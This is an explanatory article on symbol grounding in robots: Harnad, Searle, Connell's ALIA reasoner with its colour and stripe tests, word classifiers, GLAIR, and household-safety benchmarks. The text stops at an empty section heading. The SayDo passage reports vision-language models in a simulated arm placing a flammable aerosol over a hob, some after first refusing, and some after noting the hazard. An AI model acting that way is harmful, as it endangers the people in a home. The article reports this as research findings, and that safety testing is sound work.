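# Grounding language in a robot's sensing and action: the symbol grounding problem in embodied reasoning systems

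## What it means to connect a word to a robot

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a reasoning system, such as the words in a computer program, become connected to the things they stand for. It began in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. In robotics, if a robot follows spoken instructions or makes plans in words, each word must be connected to a measurement its sensors can make or a movement its motors can carry out.

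Suppose the owner of a home robot gives it two standing instructions, "Keep flammable things away from the stove" and "Bring cake to people who like cake". A programmer can write both as rules in a few minutes. If x is flammable and next to the stove, move x somewhere else. If p likes cake, take cake to p. The owner then enters three facts: item 12 is flammable, item 12 is next to the stove, and Mary likes cake. The program derives that item 12 has to be moved and that Mary should get cake.

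Both conclusions are correct, but the program has no way to find a flammable thing in a kitchen. Replacing "flammable" with "p7" everywhere would not change the conclusions. If someone enters a brick as flammable, the robot will carry it to safety. If the robot faces a counter with a brick, a newspaper and a roll of paper towel, and no one has typed in any facts, the program has nothing to reason from. Johnston and Williams, in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem* (2009), make the same point about a database for assessing terrorist threats, where the symbol nuclear_weapon has no more meaning to the software than waffle_blah.

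Working safety software has this gap too. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, built a framework that checks whether AI models plan and act safely in simulated homes, and one of its rules is very nearly the owner's first instruction:

$$G(\text{ON}(\text{FireSource}) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{NEXT\_TO}(\text{Flammable}, \text{FireSource}))$$

G means "at all times", so the formula forbids a fire source from ever being on while a flammable thing is next to it. The software fills in the two placeholders with whichever objects in the scene have the right tags. One expert tagged categories of object with their hazards, and another checked the tags. The simulator supplies the rest, including which objects are on and which are next to each other. This is a reasonable way to examine a plan because it keeps errors of perception out of the result, but objects in a real kitchen don't have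 tags.

### Rules, operators and grounding functions

A *symbol* is a token, such as "flammable" in the owner's program, that a reasoner manipulates by its form alone. A *predicate* is a symbol for a property or relation that is true or false of things. For example, flammable(x) concerns one thing, while next_to(x, stove) and likes(p, cake) each relate two. A *rule* derives a new fact from known facts. The rule "Paper things are flammable" lets the program derive flammable(item 12) from paper(item 12) without the owner typing it in. An *operator* describes when an action applies and what it does or triggers. The owner's two instructions are operators because each ends with the robot moving something.

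Jonathan Connell of IBM built a robot reasoner called ALIA around this division, and its users can add both rules and operators by talking to it. *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (Connell, 2019) describes how every rule has a degree of belief and every operator has a preference, which ALIA takes from the speaker's wording. For example, "To cha-cha you could ..." gives the new operator a preference of 0.8, while "you must always" would give it 1.2. Connell writes that the labels on the internal nodes that stand for objects and predicates are "irrelevant" and serve only for debugging.

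Rules and operators alone lead only to more symbols, so the chain has to end in a *grounding function*. This is robot-specific code that either uses sensor data to determine whether a predicate is true or carries out an action. When a user tells ALIA to "drive backward slowly", an operator passes the command to a function called base_drive. That function checks the command for "backward" or "backwards" and for modifiers such as "slowly", sets a wheel speed, and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the wheels stop and the function signals success.

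The *platform* is the particular robot body with its sensors, motors and built-in software. Connell's was a small forklift with two driven wheels, a gripper, a lift, a camera and a rangefinder, and he calls its grounding functions its "fresh-from-the-factory capabilities". Another robot can use the same rule about paper, but it often needs different code to find paper in a camera image.

This is a practical problem for anyone who wants one safety system for many robots. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HomeGuard*, note that household robots range from fixed arms to mobile manipulators, with different actions and sensors, and that writing predicates by hand becomes impractical in a cluttered room because there are too many risky combinations. They instead trained a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. It draws boxes around the object the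 robot is about to handle and anything nearby that could make the action dangerous, such as a heat source close to something flammable, before giving a verdict. The model still relies on a test for "flammable", but that test is now encoded in the network's weights, where nobody can read it as they could a hand-written predicate.

The owner's two predicates come from a companion paper, *Teaching Perception* (Connell, 2019), which uses them as examples of properties that a robot often should not test in the obvious way.

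### The learner with only a dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how the meaning of a program's symbols could belong to the program itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". His question concerned symbol systems, which he defined as sets of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine and recombine based only on their shape, and that people can interpret systematically as being about something. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition because, although it behaves as though it followed a rule about 70 degrees, it contains no such rule written in tokens.

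Harnad illustrates the problem with two versions of an example. In the difficult one, a person has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more Chinese words, so the search never reaches anything the learner understands. Cryptologists have managed something close to this with ancient scripts, but they already had a first language and a lifetime of experience to work from. In the version Harnad thinks impossible, the learner has no first language either. A purely symbolic program is in this second position, and so is the owner's program with the word "flammable". A programmer can add the definition "catches fire easily", and then definitions of "catch", "fire" and "easily", but the robot will be no better at clearing the counter.

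The forerunner of this argument is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle presented ten years earlier in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, following English instructions for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. He identifies the characters only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. A computer running these instructions as a program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program is not enough by itself for understanding.

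Defenders of symbolic models of the mind usually replied that symbols get their meaning once somebody connects the program to the world in the right way. Harnad objected that this leaves unexplained how symbols pick out the objects they refer to, which is most of what a theory of cognition has to explain. So he proposed a mechanism that builds up from the senses.

Harnad's account starts with iconic representations, which are internal copies of the pattern an object casts on the senses. A system can use these copies to judge whether two views are alike, but not to sort objects into categories, because there are too many copies and they blend into one another. Some views of a horse, for example, look much like some views of a mule. To sort objects, the system needs a categorical representation, the output of a detector that keeps only the features that reliably separate members of a category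 from things the system might confuse with them. A few detectors may be innate, but the system has to learn most of them from experience, and Harnad suggested neural networks, trained with feedback about the correct names, as a natural way to do this. An elementary word such as "horse" is then the name attached to a detector.

Other words need no detector of their own. If "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, the string "horse & stripes" is enough to define "zebra", and a person who had never seen a zebra could recognise the first one they saw.

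A robot might need detectors for only a small share of its words, because the rest could be defined from those. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) treats a dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. About 10 percent of the words form a core from which all the others can be defined, and the smallest sufficient sets inside that core contain about 1 percent of the dictionary. There are a great many such sets, so a robot's builder would have some choice about which words to tie to sensors. The 1 percent figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because definitions outside mathematics and logic are approximate, as the study notes. Even a good definition can also call for a test that the robot's owner wouldn't allow, such as trying to burn something to find out whether it "catches fire easily".

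The word "grounding" is also used more loosely than in Harnad's picture. When Zhan and colleagues measure a model's "grounding" of safety requirements, they mean its translation of English sentences into temporal logic. DeepSeek-V3.1 did this well, with about 84 percent of its formulas logically equivalent to the experts'. This translation is useful, but by Harnad's standard it only connects symbols to other symbols, as a dictionary does.

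### Whether the test works and whether the word means anything

People who argue about symbol grounding are often answering different questions. The practical question is whether the robot's *test*, the procedure it uses to decide whether a predicate holds, tracks the property. A good test for flammability comes out positive for flammable things and negative for the rest in the kitchens where the robot will work. The philosophical question is whether the symbol means anything to the machine itself.

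Correct behaviour does not settle even the practical question, as a driving example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) shows. A car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its neural network learns to detect both, but the only feedback it gets in training is whether stopping or going was correct. Since either symbol produces a stop, the network can learn a red_light symbol that also fires for pedestrians and still get every training decision right. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. Suppose an engineer then adds an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the street. Because the pedestrian symbol does not fire when a pedestrian is present, the car drives on. The shortcut also undermines formal checking, because a proof that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true gives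 little assurance if the symbol can be false when a pedestrian is there.

A stove robot could fail in the same way. If every flammable object in its training happened to be paper, a paper detector would make no mistakes until someone left an aerosol can by the burner. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, asks what a symbol is grounded *as*, and in which contexts, instead of whether it is grounded. Because of failures like these, that is probably the most useful version of the practical question. The car's red_light was grounded as "red light or pedestrian", which nobody could have distinguished from "red light" in ordinary traffic.

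Even a test that works does not guarantee the right action. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) put six current vision-language models in control of a simulated robot arm. In one task, the arm holds a flammable aerosol over a hob it has just switched off, and the operator says "Put it down in front of you". The models put it down in 28 of 60 runs, including runs in which they first refused but gave way when the operator insisted. When asked in a chat what an imagined robot should do in the same situation, they chose the unsafe action in 6 of 60 runs. Across all eleven tasks, the unsafe share rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent in the simulator, but only the three models with public weights showed an increase. When giving commands one at a time, the models flagged the hazard before acting in 55 percent of the unsafe runs and never mentioned it in 32 percent. The runs with no mention of the hazard may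 be failures to connect the word with the scene. In the others, the model had made the connection and acted anyway, so a better detector would not have helped.

None of this answers the philosophical question of whether a robot understands its words, and Searle would say that no detector could. He considered the proposal to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, and responded by imagining himself in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know either fact and is still only matching shapes. Harnad is more hopeful. He holds that a system's meanings are its own if its symbols combine properly and it can discriminate, identify and describe everything they refer to. He adds that this doesn't guarantee the system has captured subjective meaning, but that it is the closest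 anyone can hope to get.

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, divides the symbol grounding problem into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce the behaviour and function of meaning in artificial systems. The hard problem is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, which he ties to conscious experience. He considers only the easy problem urgent. He is not convinced by claims that robots have already solved the whole problem, because "a model of lactation does not produce milk" and because the robots' programmers decide what counts as success.

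Large language models have reopened the dispute. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, holds that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, the link from words to their referents through sensing and acting. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that adding a camera may not supply this grounding. These models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and tying the vector for a word to the vector for an image connects one representation to another but leaves open how either comes to be about anything in the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) looks for the connection in the training text, where people's use of words to refer to things has left patterns that a model can learn as stable numerical relations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and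 write.

The questions of whether a robot applies a word correctly and whether it means anything by that word can have opposite answers for the same machine. A robot with a reliable flammability test can help prevent kitchen fires even if Searle is right that it means nothing by "flammable". A machine that did mean something by the word could still fail to recognize that aerosol cans are flammable, as many people do.

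### Four questions for any word

Connecting a word to a particular robot raises four practical questions: what test decides whether the word applies, how much computing time and physical action the test requires, when it gives the wrong answer, and what changes on another platform. Connell notes that some recognisers answer yes or no for a single category, so sorting an object into one of N categories can take N runs, and that a robot sent to fetch the Advil may have to see the back of the bottle to read the label.

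All four questions have short answers for one phrase used with Connell's forklift. Its user told it, "If something is very close then drive backwards". The test for "very close" is a rangefinder reading below 5 centimetres. This test adds almost no work, because the robot already monitors that sensor continuously. It can miss a low object right in front of the wheels, because the sensor measures along a narrow beam from the top of the gripper, parallel to the floor. A 5-centimetre threshold would be far too short for a heavier robot that needs half a metre to stop, so the engineer would have to change the number, and perhaps the sensor, though the user's sentence could stay the same.

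## "Striped": a spoken rule that calls a camera test

Connell's forklift has a rangefinder that measures distance but no sensor that detects stripes directly. To check whether something is striped, the robot has to run a program on a camera image, and ALIA runs that program only when the user's advice calls for it.

Connell's example uses two spoken sentences. "Orange striped things are tigers" becomes a rule, and "To find out what something is, you could check if it is striped" becomes an operator. The rule lets the robot conclude that something orange and striped is a tiger, but it doesn't make the robot look for those features. The operator makes it check for stripes, but the robot still needs the rule to interpret the result. Connell compares this to finding out what language someone speaks. Asking about the person's nationality first is good advice, but the conclusion also requires a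 separate rule that people from Brazil probably speak Portuguese.

### How a sentence becomes a rule

A laptop near the robot handles the speech and the reasoning. Its speech recogniser uses a grammar, a set of phrasings that make sense for this robot. Connell reports that, because of the grammar, the recogniser never mistakes "pick up the block" in a foreign accent for "peacock the block". The laptop then splits the sentence into its parts and builds a small network from them. For the tiger rule, the network has a node for an unnamed object with links to the qualities "orange" and "striped", and the conclusion adds that the object is a kind of "tiger".

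The robot needs to hear the sentence only once because the sentence just connects tests that already exist. A system based on statistical learning may need hundreds of examples. A programmer had to write the stripe test in advance, since no sentence could have created it.

### Three layers of memory

ALIA keeps its facts in three layers. The *attention buffer* holds recent facts and commands, and keeps each one briefly after ALIA has dealt with it. *Working memory* holds other facts connected with those items. The *halo* holds the conclusions that rules have drawn, which Connell likens to facts on the tip of your tongue. No rule can build on a fact while it is in the halo, and the fact moves into the attention buffer only if some operator needs it.

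Connell limits deduction to two steps. Without a limit, a program that knows every number has a successor would start from 2 and count forever. Rules that people supply also tend to make sense locally but contradict one another over long chains of deduction. The limit also reduces computation, because ALIA recalculates the halo whenever the facts change.

The limit could matter for safety. Inferring that a newspaper is dangerous near a stove takes three steps, from "newspaper" to "paper" to "flammable" to "dangerous near a stove". ALIA would not reach the last step unless an operator had asked for one of the intermediate facts. Connell mentions that merging rules can give deeper lookahead, but says this is often unnecessary.

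Operators work through *directives*, tags that specify how ALIA should treat a piece of the network. ALIA has ten, and five are enough to follow the tiger example.

| Directive | What it does | In the tiger example |
|---|---|---|
| NOTE | Puts a new fact in the attention buffer | The object is close |
| FIND | Looks for something that fits a description | What kind of thing is it? |
| CHK | Settles a yes-or-no question | Is it striped? |
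| DO | Carries out an action | Flee |
| FCN | Calls a grounding function | Run the stripe test |

The directives differ mainly in how they handle failure. A NOTE counts as dealt with even if every operator that responds to it fails, since the fact hasn't changed. A DO fails if no operator can carry it out. Just before any DO, ALIA also runs every operator that applies at that point, which lets a user forbid actions such as grabbing a person.

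If several operators fit, ALIA picks one at random, but is more likely to pick operators with a higher preference and those whose conditions match the situation in more detail.

### Running away from a tiger

In Connell's video, the user tells the robot to drive forward slowly, and a toy tiger stands in its path. The vision software models the colour of the surface under the robot and treats anything that differs from it as an object. At first it tracks the tiger only as an unnamed shape. It judges the distance from how low the bottom of the shape sits in the image, and when the tiger is about 10 centimetres away it posts a NOTE that something is close. This demonstration doesn't use the rangefinder, which the robot's "very close" test used.

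The NOTE triggers an operator that encodes the advice to identify anything close, and this operator posts a FIND for the kind of object. Two other operators can help, one by finding the object's colour and the other by checking it for stripes. If their preferences are equal, ALIA chooses at random which to try first. Connell's walkthrough starts with colour.

The colour operator leads to the grounding function class_color, which examines the part of the image that contains the tiger. The function posts its answer, a NOTE that the object is orange, in the attention buffer, where any rule can use it, instead of returning it to the operator. One rule concludes that the object has a warm colour, but nothing needs that fact, so it stays in the halo. The search for a colour has succeeded, but the search for a kind has not, so ALIA tries the second operator. This issues a CHK for stripes, which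 calls another grounding function, det_texture. That function posts a NOTE that the object is striped.

Both conditions of the taught rule are now met, so it puts "tiger" in the halo. Since the original FIND was looking for this sort of fact, ALIA moves "tiger" into the attention buffer, where it triggers an operator for fleeing from tigers. The user has already explained how to flee with the sentence "To flee move backward and say save me master", so the robot backs away and says the phrase.

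Connell's only evidence that this works is the video. He reports no success rates, no number of attempts and no trials with other orange or striped objects. The video shows that a spoken sentence can control the robot's wheels through two camera tests, but it doesn't show how often the robot would flee from a traffic cone. The best way to judge that is to look at what the two tests compute.

### What the two tests compute

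The class_color function first converts the object's pixels from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and intensity. It sorts pixels with enough colour into six bins by hue: red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple. It sorts the rest into black, grey and white bins by brightness. It then counts the pixels in each of the nine bins and reports one or more colours based on the relative counts.

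*Extensible Grounding of Speech for Robot Instruction* (Connell, 2018) gives exact cut-offs for an earlier robot, ELI, which used the same nine colours to pick up objects from a table. If the largest colour bin is twice as large as any other, ELI reports only that colour. Otherwise, it also reports every colour whose bin is more than 30 percent the size of the largest. ELI describes a Tylenol bottle as "white with a little red".

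These cut-offs would work better for a tiger than for a zebra. Suppose a toy tiger is 50 percent orange, 35 percent black and 15 percent white. Orange is not twice as common as black, so the test reports both colors, and the tiger rule's requirement for orange is met. Now suppose a toy zebra is 70 percent white and 30 percent black. White is more than twice as common as black, so the test reports only white. A rule that zebras are black, white and striped would then fail, even if the robot detected the stripes. Connell doesn't say whether the forklift uses the same cut-offs, but any fixed cut-off will have cases like this close to it.

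A warm lamp can push a yellow object towards orange, and glare can turn a coloured patch white. Connell put a polarising filter on the camera to reduce glare, and his software smooths the image over time to keep colours stable. The software also has no bin for brown. Since brown is roughly a dark orange, a brown cushion with black stripes might well be classified as a tiger.

The stripe test ignores colour. It converts the image to shades of grey and applies two Sobel filters, which measure how sharply brightness changes from left to right and from top to bottom. The software keeps the strong responses, joins neighbouring ones into lines and discards lines below a minimum length. It then estimates how much of the object the remaining lines cover. The object counts as striped if there are enough lines and they cover enough of it.

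This procedure detects many long edges but doesn't check whether they are parallel or evenly spaced, so a tartan blanket, a wicker basket or a radiator could pass. It can also miss real stripes. Red and green stripes of equal brightness disappear when the software converts the image to grey. Stripes on a distant object may be too short to count, and diagonal stripes produce a weaker response from each filter than upright ones of the same contrast.

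Both tests also depend on the robot having found the object. An orange tiger on an orange rug may not stand out from the surface, and then neither test runs. Even if both tests are right, the conclusion may be wrong. An orange traffic cone with white bands is orange and striped, so the robot will conclude from the rule that it is a tiger. The user can lower ALIA's degree of belief in the conclusion by saying "usually" when stating the rule, but the robot has no other test that could tell a cone from a tiger.

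### How advice decides which tests run

A robot could avoid some of these errors by running more tests on everything it sees, but this would take more computing time. Other researchers have weighed this tradeoff by assigning a penalty to each test and a reward to each correct answer. Connell argues that time is easy to include in such a calculation but that social penalties, such as the penalty for poking someone, are not. His robot relies on the user's advice to choose tests.

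In a second example, the user says "A black and white and striped thing is a zebra" and then tells the robot to stop and beep if a zebra is close. The advice about identifying close objects still applies, so the robot checks a zebra's colour and looks for stripes, as it did with the tiger.

Connell then considers different advice. The robot should find out the colour of anything close, and "If something is orange check if it is striped". It still flees from the tiger, but it stops after the colour test with the zebra because it has no advice to look for stripes on a black and white object. The blue mug in the table is an added case, worked out from how FIND tries each operator in turn.

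| Close object | Advice to identify anything close | Advice to check only orange things for stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Toy tiger | Colour and stripe tests; flees | Colour and stripe tests; flees |
| Toy zebra | Colour and stripe tests; stops and beeps | Colour test only; no reaction |
| Plain blue mug | Colour and stripe tests; no reaction | Colour test only; no reaction |

The second kind of advice lets the robot skip a test on every mug but makes it miss every zebra. The stripe test is identical in both columns, so measuring its accuracy in a laboratory would not reveal this failure. To predict it, an engineer would also need to know what the owner had told the robot. The owner could fix it by adding a sentence about black and white things, but would first have to notice that the robot was ignoring zebras.

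### "Drive forward"

Commands reach the robot's motors through the same mechanism. In Connell's other video, the user teaches the robot to dance. The cha-cha is a drive forward and then back, the shimmy is a left turn and then a right one, and a dance is the cha-cha followed by the shimmy. When the user says "Please dance", ALIA expands the command into four simple movements, each of which matches an operator that calls a grounding function.

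The driving operator applies to any DO with the word "drive" and a direction, and base_drive handles the details. One operator therefore covers "drive forward", "drive backwards" and "drive forward slowly".

If base_drive signals failure, ALIA looks for another operator that can drive the robot forward. If there is none, "drive forward" fails, and ALIA looks for another way to do the cha-cha, then for another way to dance. But base_drive has little means of detecting failure, because it reports success when its timer runs out. Connell says that a robot that tracked its position in the room could signal failure if the position wasn't changing, but this robot doesn't track its position. If its wheels were spinning against a table leg, base_drive would still report success, and ALIA would go on to the next step of the dance.

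The turning function has "left" and "counterclockwise" built in as synonyms, but a programmer might leave out others. Connell's example is "widdershins", an old word for counterclockwise. The user can add it as an operator, "To turn widdershins turn counterclockwise", or as a rule, "Widdershins means counterclockwise".

The rule is the better choice when the missing word is a verb. Suppose the programmer wrote the function for "rotate" and the user says "turn". An operator for "turn left" doesn't cover "turn right", and the user may need more operators for turning quickly or slowly. The rule "turn means rotate" links "turn" to the existing action without changing the direction or speed. On a robot whose grounding functions use different words, a few such rules could let the owner keep all the dances.

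### Learning a test from examples

Anyone who can read code can see why Connell's stripe test accepts a radiator, but a programmer has to write a new test for each new property. A learned test is trained on examples instead.

ELI could also learn nouns when the user pointed at an object and named it. If the user pointed at a bottle and said "This object is aspirin", the robot stored the bottle's rough size, shape and colour counts, and later looked for the closest match. The speech recogniser sometimes wrote down "offering" instead of "aspirin". Connell found that this did no harm when the user asked for the bottle, because the recogniser made the same mistake again and the robot still found the right object. The mistake matters when the robot looks the word up elsewhere, such as in ELI's database of the user's drug restrictions. In one demonstration, this database stopped ELI from handing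 aspirin to someone who couldn't tolerate it, but a search for "offering" would probably have found no warning.

The *words-as-classifiers* approach learns a separate test for every word. Schlangen, Zarrieß and Kennington (2015), in *Resolving References to Objects in Photographs using the Words-As-Classifiers Model*, applied it to photographs in which people had described particular objects, with phrases such as "brown shirt guy on right". An image-recognition network turned each object into 1,024 numbers, and seven more recorded such things as its position and size. For each word that appeared at least 40 times in the training descriptions, they trained a classifier that takes these numbers and returns a score between 0 and 1:

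$$f_w(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{a}_w \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_w)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of numbers for the object. Training sets the weights $\mathbf{a}_w$ and the constant $b_w$ for the word $w$.

Every object that someone had described with the word served as a positive example. For each of these, the software drew five negative examples at random from objects whose descriptions didn't contain the word. Schlangen and colleagues acknowledge that this method is rough. A man in a striped shirt described only as "guy on right" can end up as a negative example for "striped".

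To interpret a phrase, the software turns each word's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the objects in the photograph. It then multiplies the shares for object $i$ and rescales the results with $Z$ so that they add up to 1 again:

$$P(i \mid w_1, \dots, w_k) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(i \mid w_j)$$

Suppose a photograph contains an orange ball and a toy tiger. "Orange" gives the ball a share of 0.6 and the tiger 0.4, while "striped" gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each object's shares gives 0.06 for the ball and 0.36 for the tiger, so the tiger wins with about 86 percent of the total. This graded version of ALIA's rule lets a strong score on one word make up for a weak score on the other.

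The method suits a command such as "bring me the striped one" better than a warning about tigers. Since the shares always add up to 1, the method picks an object even if nothing in the room is striped. A robot deciding whether to flee would need to compare the original scores with a threshold, which raises the same problem of choosing one as in the hand-written test.

On the first set of photographs, the software picked the right object 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. It scored 61 percent on a second set and 43 percent on a third, which had much longer descriptions. More complex neural networks of the time reached 73, 70 and 61 percent on the same three sets. Much of the software's accuracy came from position. On the first set, classifiers given only an object's position and size scored 60 percent, while those given only its appearance scored 53 percent.

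All these results came from photographs in which people had already outlined the objects, which nobody does for a robot. When software had to propose the outlines, accuracy on the first set fell to 9 percent. On the second set, where the proposals were much better, it was 52 percent. The learned tests, like Connell's, depend heavily on whatever finds the objects.

The classifier for "stripes", one of the two words in the tiger rule, was among the best 155 of 793, with an average precision above 0.85. This measure combines how many of the objects a classifier picks out are correct with how many of the correct ones it finds. Classifiers for colour words, such as the rule's "orange", averaged only 0.6. Schlangen and colleagues suggest that the image-recognition network was less suited to properties such as colour because its makers had trained it to name kinds of object. So in 2015 a robot builder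 might have done best with a learned test for stripes and Connell's simple pixel count for orange.

Torres-Fonseca, Henry and Kennington (2022), in *Symbol and Communicative Grounding through Object Permanence with a Mobile Robot*, put word classifiers on a machine much like Connell's. The machine, Cozmo, is a small commercial robot with tracks, a lift and a camera. It drove around a table with seven objects on it, stopped in front of one and waited up to ten seconds for a person to speak. It then used the last word it heard as a label for the object in view. Cozmo started with no vocabulary, but the software that located objects and converted them to numbers had already learned from pictures paired with words.

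The experiment compared two versions of the robot, one of which kept a map of where it had seen each object. People talked more to the robot with the map, and it correctly identified significantly more objects. So the learned words were useful partly because the robot remembered where things were, which is separate from the classifiers.

A robot that learns from so few objects can confuse the meanings of words. If the only red thing on the table is also the only can, "red" and "can" get the same positive examples, and the robot can't tell which word refers to the colour. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues chose objects that shared some colours and shapes, which helps the robot tell the words apart, but the owner of a home robot is unlikely to choose objects so carefully.

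Kennington and Schlangen (2025), in *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, propose using such classifiers inside symbolic systems. A predicate such as red(x) returns true or false but doesn't specify how to decide which. A classifier can help by estimating the probability that x is red. Kennington and Schlangen concede that the classifiers combine poorly into phrases, because each one learns its word more or less independently of the others. In the 2015 study, for example, the software wrongly chose the leftmost person when given "second person from left".

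Kennington and Schlangen also describe an earlier proposal to give each word a file that can hold both a definition and a classifier. A robot could then start with the definition of a zebra as a horse with stripes, as in Harnad's example, and add a classifier after it had seen some zebras. Connell suggests a similar route for ALIA. If the user says "The bottle to the left of the green box is Advil", the robot can find the part of the image this describes and send that part to a neural network as a labelled example.

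### Adding a language model

Better tests would not help a user whose sentence doesn't fit ALIA's grammar. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes using a large language model to translate ordinary speech into simple commands or a formal notation. A separate agent, which people teach through conversation, would then connect the result to objects in its surroundings and decide what to do. This agent would run on Soar, a long-established framework for building reasoning agents, with separate memories for facts, past events and skills.

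One of their examples is the instruction "make right around corner of counter", taken from a person's description of a video. ChatGPT first shortened it to "Make right around counter corner", which a simple parser still couldn't handle. When told in a second request that "make right" was the difficulty, it produced two commands, to walk forward and to turn right around the counter. With ALIA, the user would have had to notice the problem and teach the synonym.

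In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, Lindes and Skiker (2025) report three small experiments with the ChatGPT of August 2025 rather than tests of the full system, which they had not built. They planned to test it in a simulated house that would give the agent a list of objects instead of camera images, so the agent would not need a working camera test like det_texture.

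The first experiment tested whether ChatGPT could match ten descriptions of cabinets and drawers in a kitchen to the right objects, under eight versions of the prompt. ChatGPT received a list of which objects were next to which, so it didn't have to do any geometry. It got 55 of the 80 answers right, and its best score with any one prompt was eight out of ten. It always found "the drawer next to the fridge" but was wrong six times out of eight about "The second cabinet to the left of the microwave". Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but Lindes and Skiker's remedy doesn't depend on that. They would have the model translate the description into logical steps and let the agent carry them out.

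In the second experiment, ChatGPT had to choose where to store household objects. It put potatoes in the fridge, listed a houseplant under perishable food and often named every kitchen drawer instead of just one. The agent could correct such answers by remembering where it had found the object before, or by asking the owner.

The third experiment began with a recipe for scrambled eggs. ChatGPT had to rewrite it using only twelve kinds of command, such as "Pick up", "Pour" and "Wait until". On the third attempt, after changes to the prompt, it produced a list of 28 commands. Lindes and Skiker consider these mostly easy for their agent to understand, but say it would need other ways to learn how to crack an egg or recognise melted butter, because those tasks depend on perception and motor control.

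Some of the commands would cause trouble even for a robot that could do all this. The recipe asks for a pinch of salt, which became "Pick up salt" and "Put down salt in bowl". A robot whose test for "salt" finds the salt shaker would put the shaker in with the eggs. Later the robot has to stir the eggs in the pan, but it has already put down the fork and has received no command to pick up the spatula.

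## "Pick up the cup": one command on different robot bodies

"Pick up" was one of the twelve commands in Lindes and Skiker's recipe experiment. The same command requires different movements from different robots. Connell's forklift would have to drive up to the cup, close its gripper and raise its lift. A humanoid has to plan where each finger goes, and may have to step closer or bend down first. In a simulator, picking up the cup may only mean changing a record so that the cup's position follows the hand's.

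How a robot grounds the word "cup" also depends on its body. A robot with a camera can look for the right shape, while a robot with only a rangefinder can tell that something is there but not whether it is a cup or a tin of beans. An engineer who changes the body therefore wants to know how much of the software must change too.

### One reasoner in five bodies

GLAIR, short for "grounded layered architecture with integrated reasoning", was an early attempt to keep that change small. Its reasoner, Cassie, ran on one physical robot and in four simulations (Shapiro and Ismail, 2003, *Anchoring in a grounded layered architecture with integrated reasoning*). The physical robot was a Nomad 200, a wheeled machine with sonar, bumpers and two cameras, which worked in a room 17 feet square. A yellow cube stood in for a human supervisor, Stu, and a blue cube for another human, Bill. A green ball and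 three red balls stood in for other robots.

GLAIR has three levels. Cassie reasons at the *knowledge level*, which holds Cassie's beliefs, plans and a term for everything Cassie has thought of, including people, colours and actions. The *perceptuo-motor level* holds the features that the robot can detect and the routines for its basic actions. The *sensori-actuator level* runs the cameras and motors. The middle level is divided into three parts, some of which stay the same when the robot body changes.

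| Level | What it holds | On a different body |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge level | Terms, beliefs and plans | No change |
| Perceptuo-motor level, top | Functions for basic actions, such as finding and going | No change |
| Perceptuo-motor level, middle | Codes for colours and shapes, and links to the code below | A new file |
| Perceptuo-motor level, bottom | Practised behaviours, written in C | Depends on the body |
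| Sensori-actuator level | Control of sensors and motors | Specific to the body |

The command "Find Bill" shows how the levels connect. At the knowledge level, Bill is represented by the term b6, which a camera cannot use directly. GLAIR aligns this term with a colour feature and a shape feature. On the Nomad, these were 13 and 21, the vision system's codes for blue and cube. The top of the perceptuo-motor level passes the pair down to the sensori-actuator level, which moves the cameras until a blue cube comes into view.

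The code for "blue" was different in other bodies. It was a whole number on the Nomad and in the Nomad's own simulator, a text string in a simulation viewed through a web browser, and a Lisp symbol in the remaining two. One of those two had no graphics and printed what Cassie would have done. These differences didn't affect Cassie's reasoning, because the knowledge level never uses the codes.

General words fill in only part of the pair. "Blue" gives a colour but no shape, and "person" gives a shape, a cube, but no colour. By combining such partial descriptions, Cassie can recognise something it has only been told about. If the owner of a better-equipped Cassie said that Harry was a tall, fat, bearded man, and each of those words were linked to a feature, Cassie could combine the features and pick Harry out on the street.

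The test for "person" takes little work, and sometimes none. Cassie keeps a record of what it is looking at, so when a user told it to find a robot while it was already looking at one, it didn't move the cameras. But the test's reliability depends on what is in the room. A cardboard box would pass as a person, and Stu himself, unlike the cube, would fail. The three red balls all have the same description, so Cassie can't tell them apart by looking.

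Shapiro and Ismail's result is narrower than "one reasoner in five bodies" suggests, because four of the bodies were simulations that stood in for the fifth, and all five represented the world by colour and shape. None of them picked anything up. Users could tell Cassie to find, look at, go to, follow or talk to something, to wander, or to stop.

"Pick up the cup" would have been harder for the design to support. An engineer would have to add a basic action at the top of the perceptuo-motor level and a grasping routine below it. Grasping with a gripper requires the cup's width and the direction of its handle, which a pair of codes for colour and shape doesn't include. A five-fingered hand requires even more information. Some of the code that carried over between simulations would probably have to change when moving from a gripper to a hand.

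### When a sensor is missing

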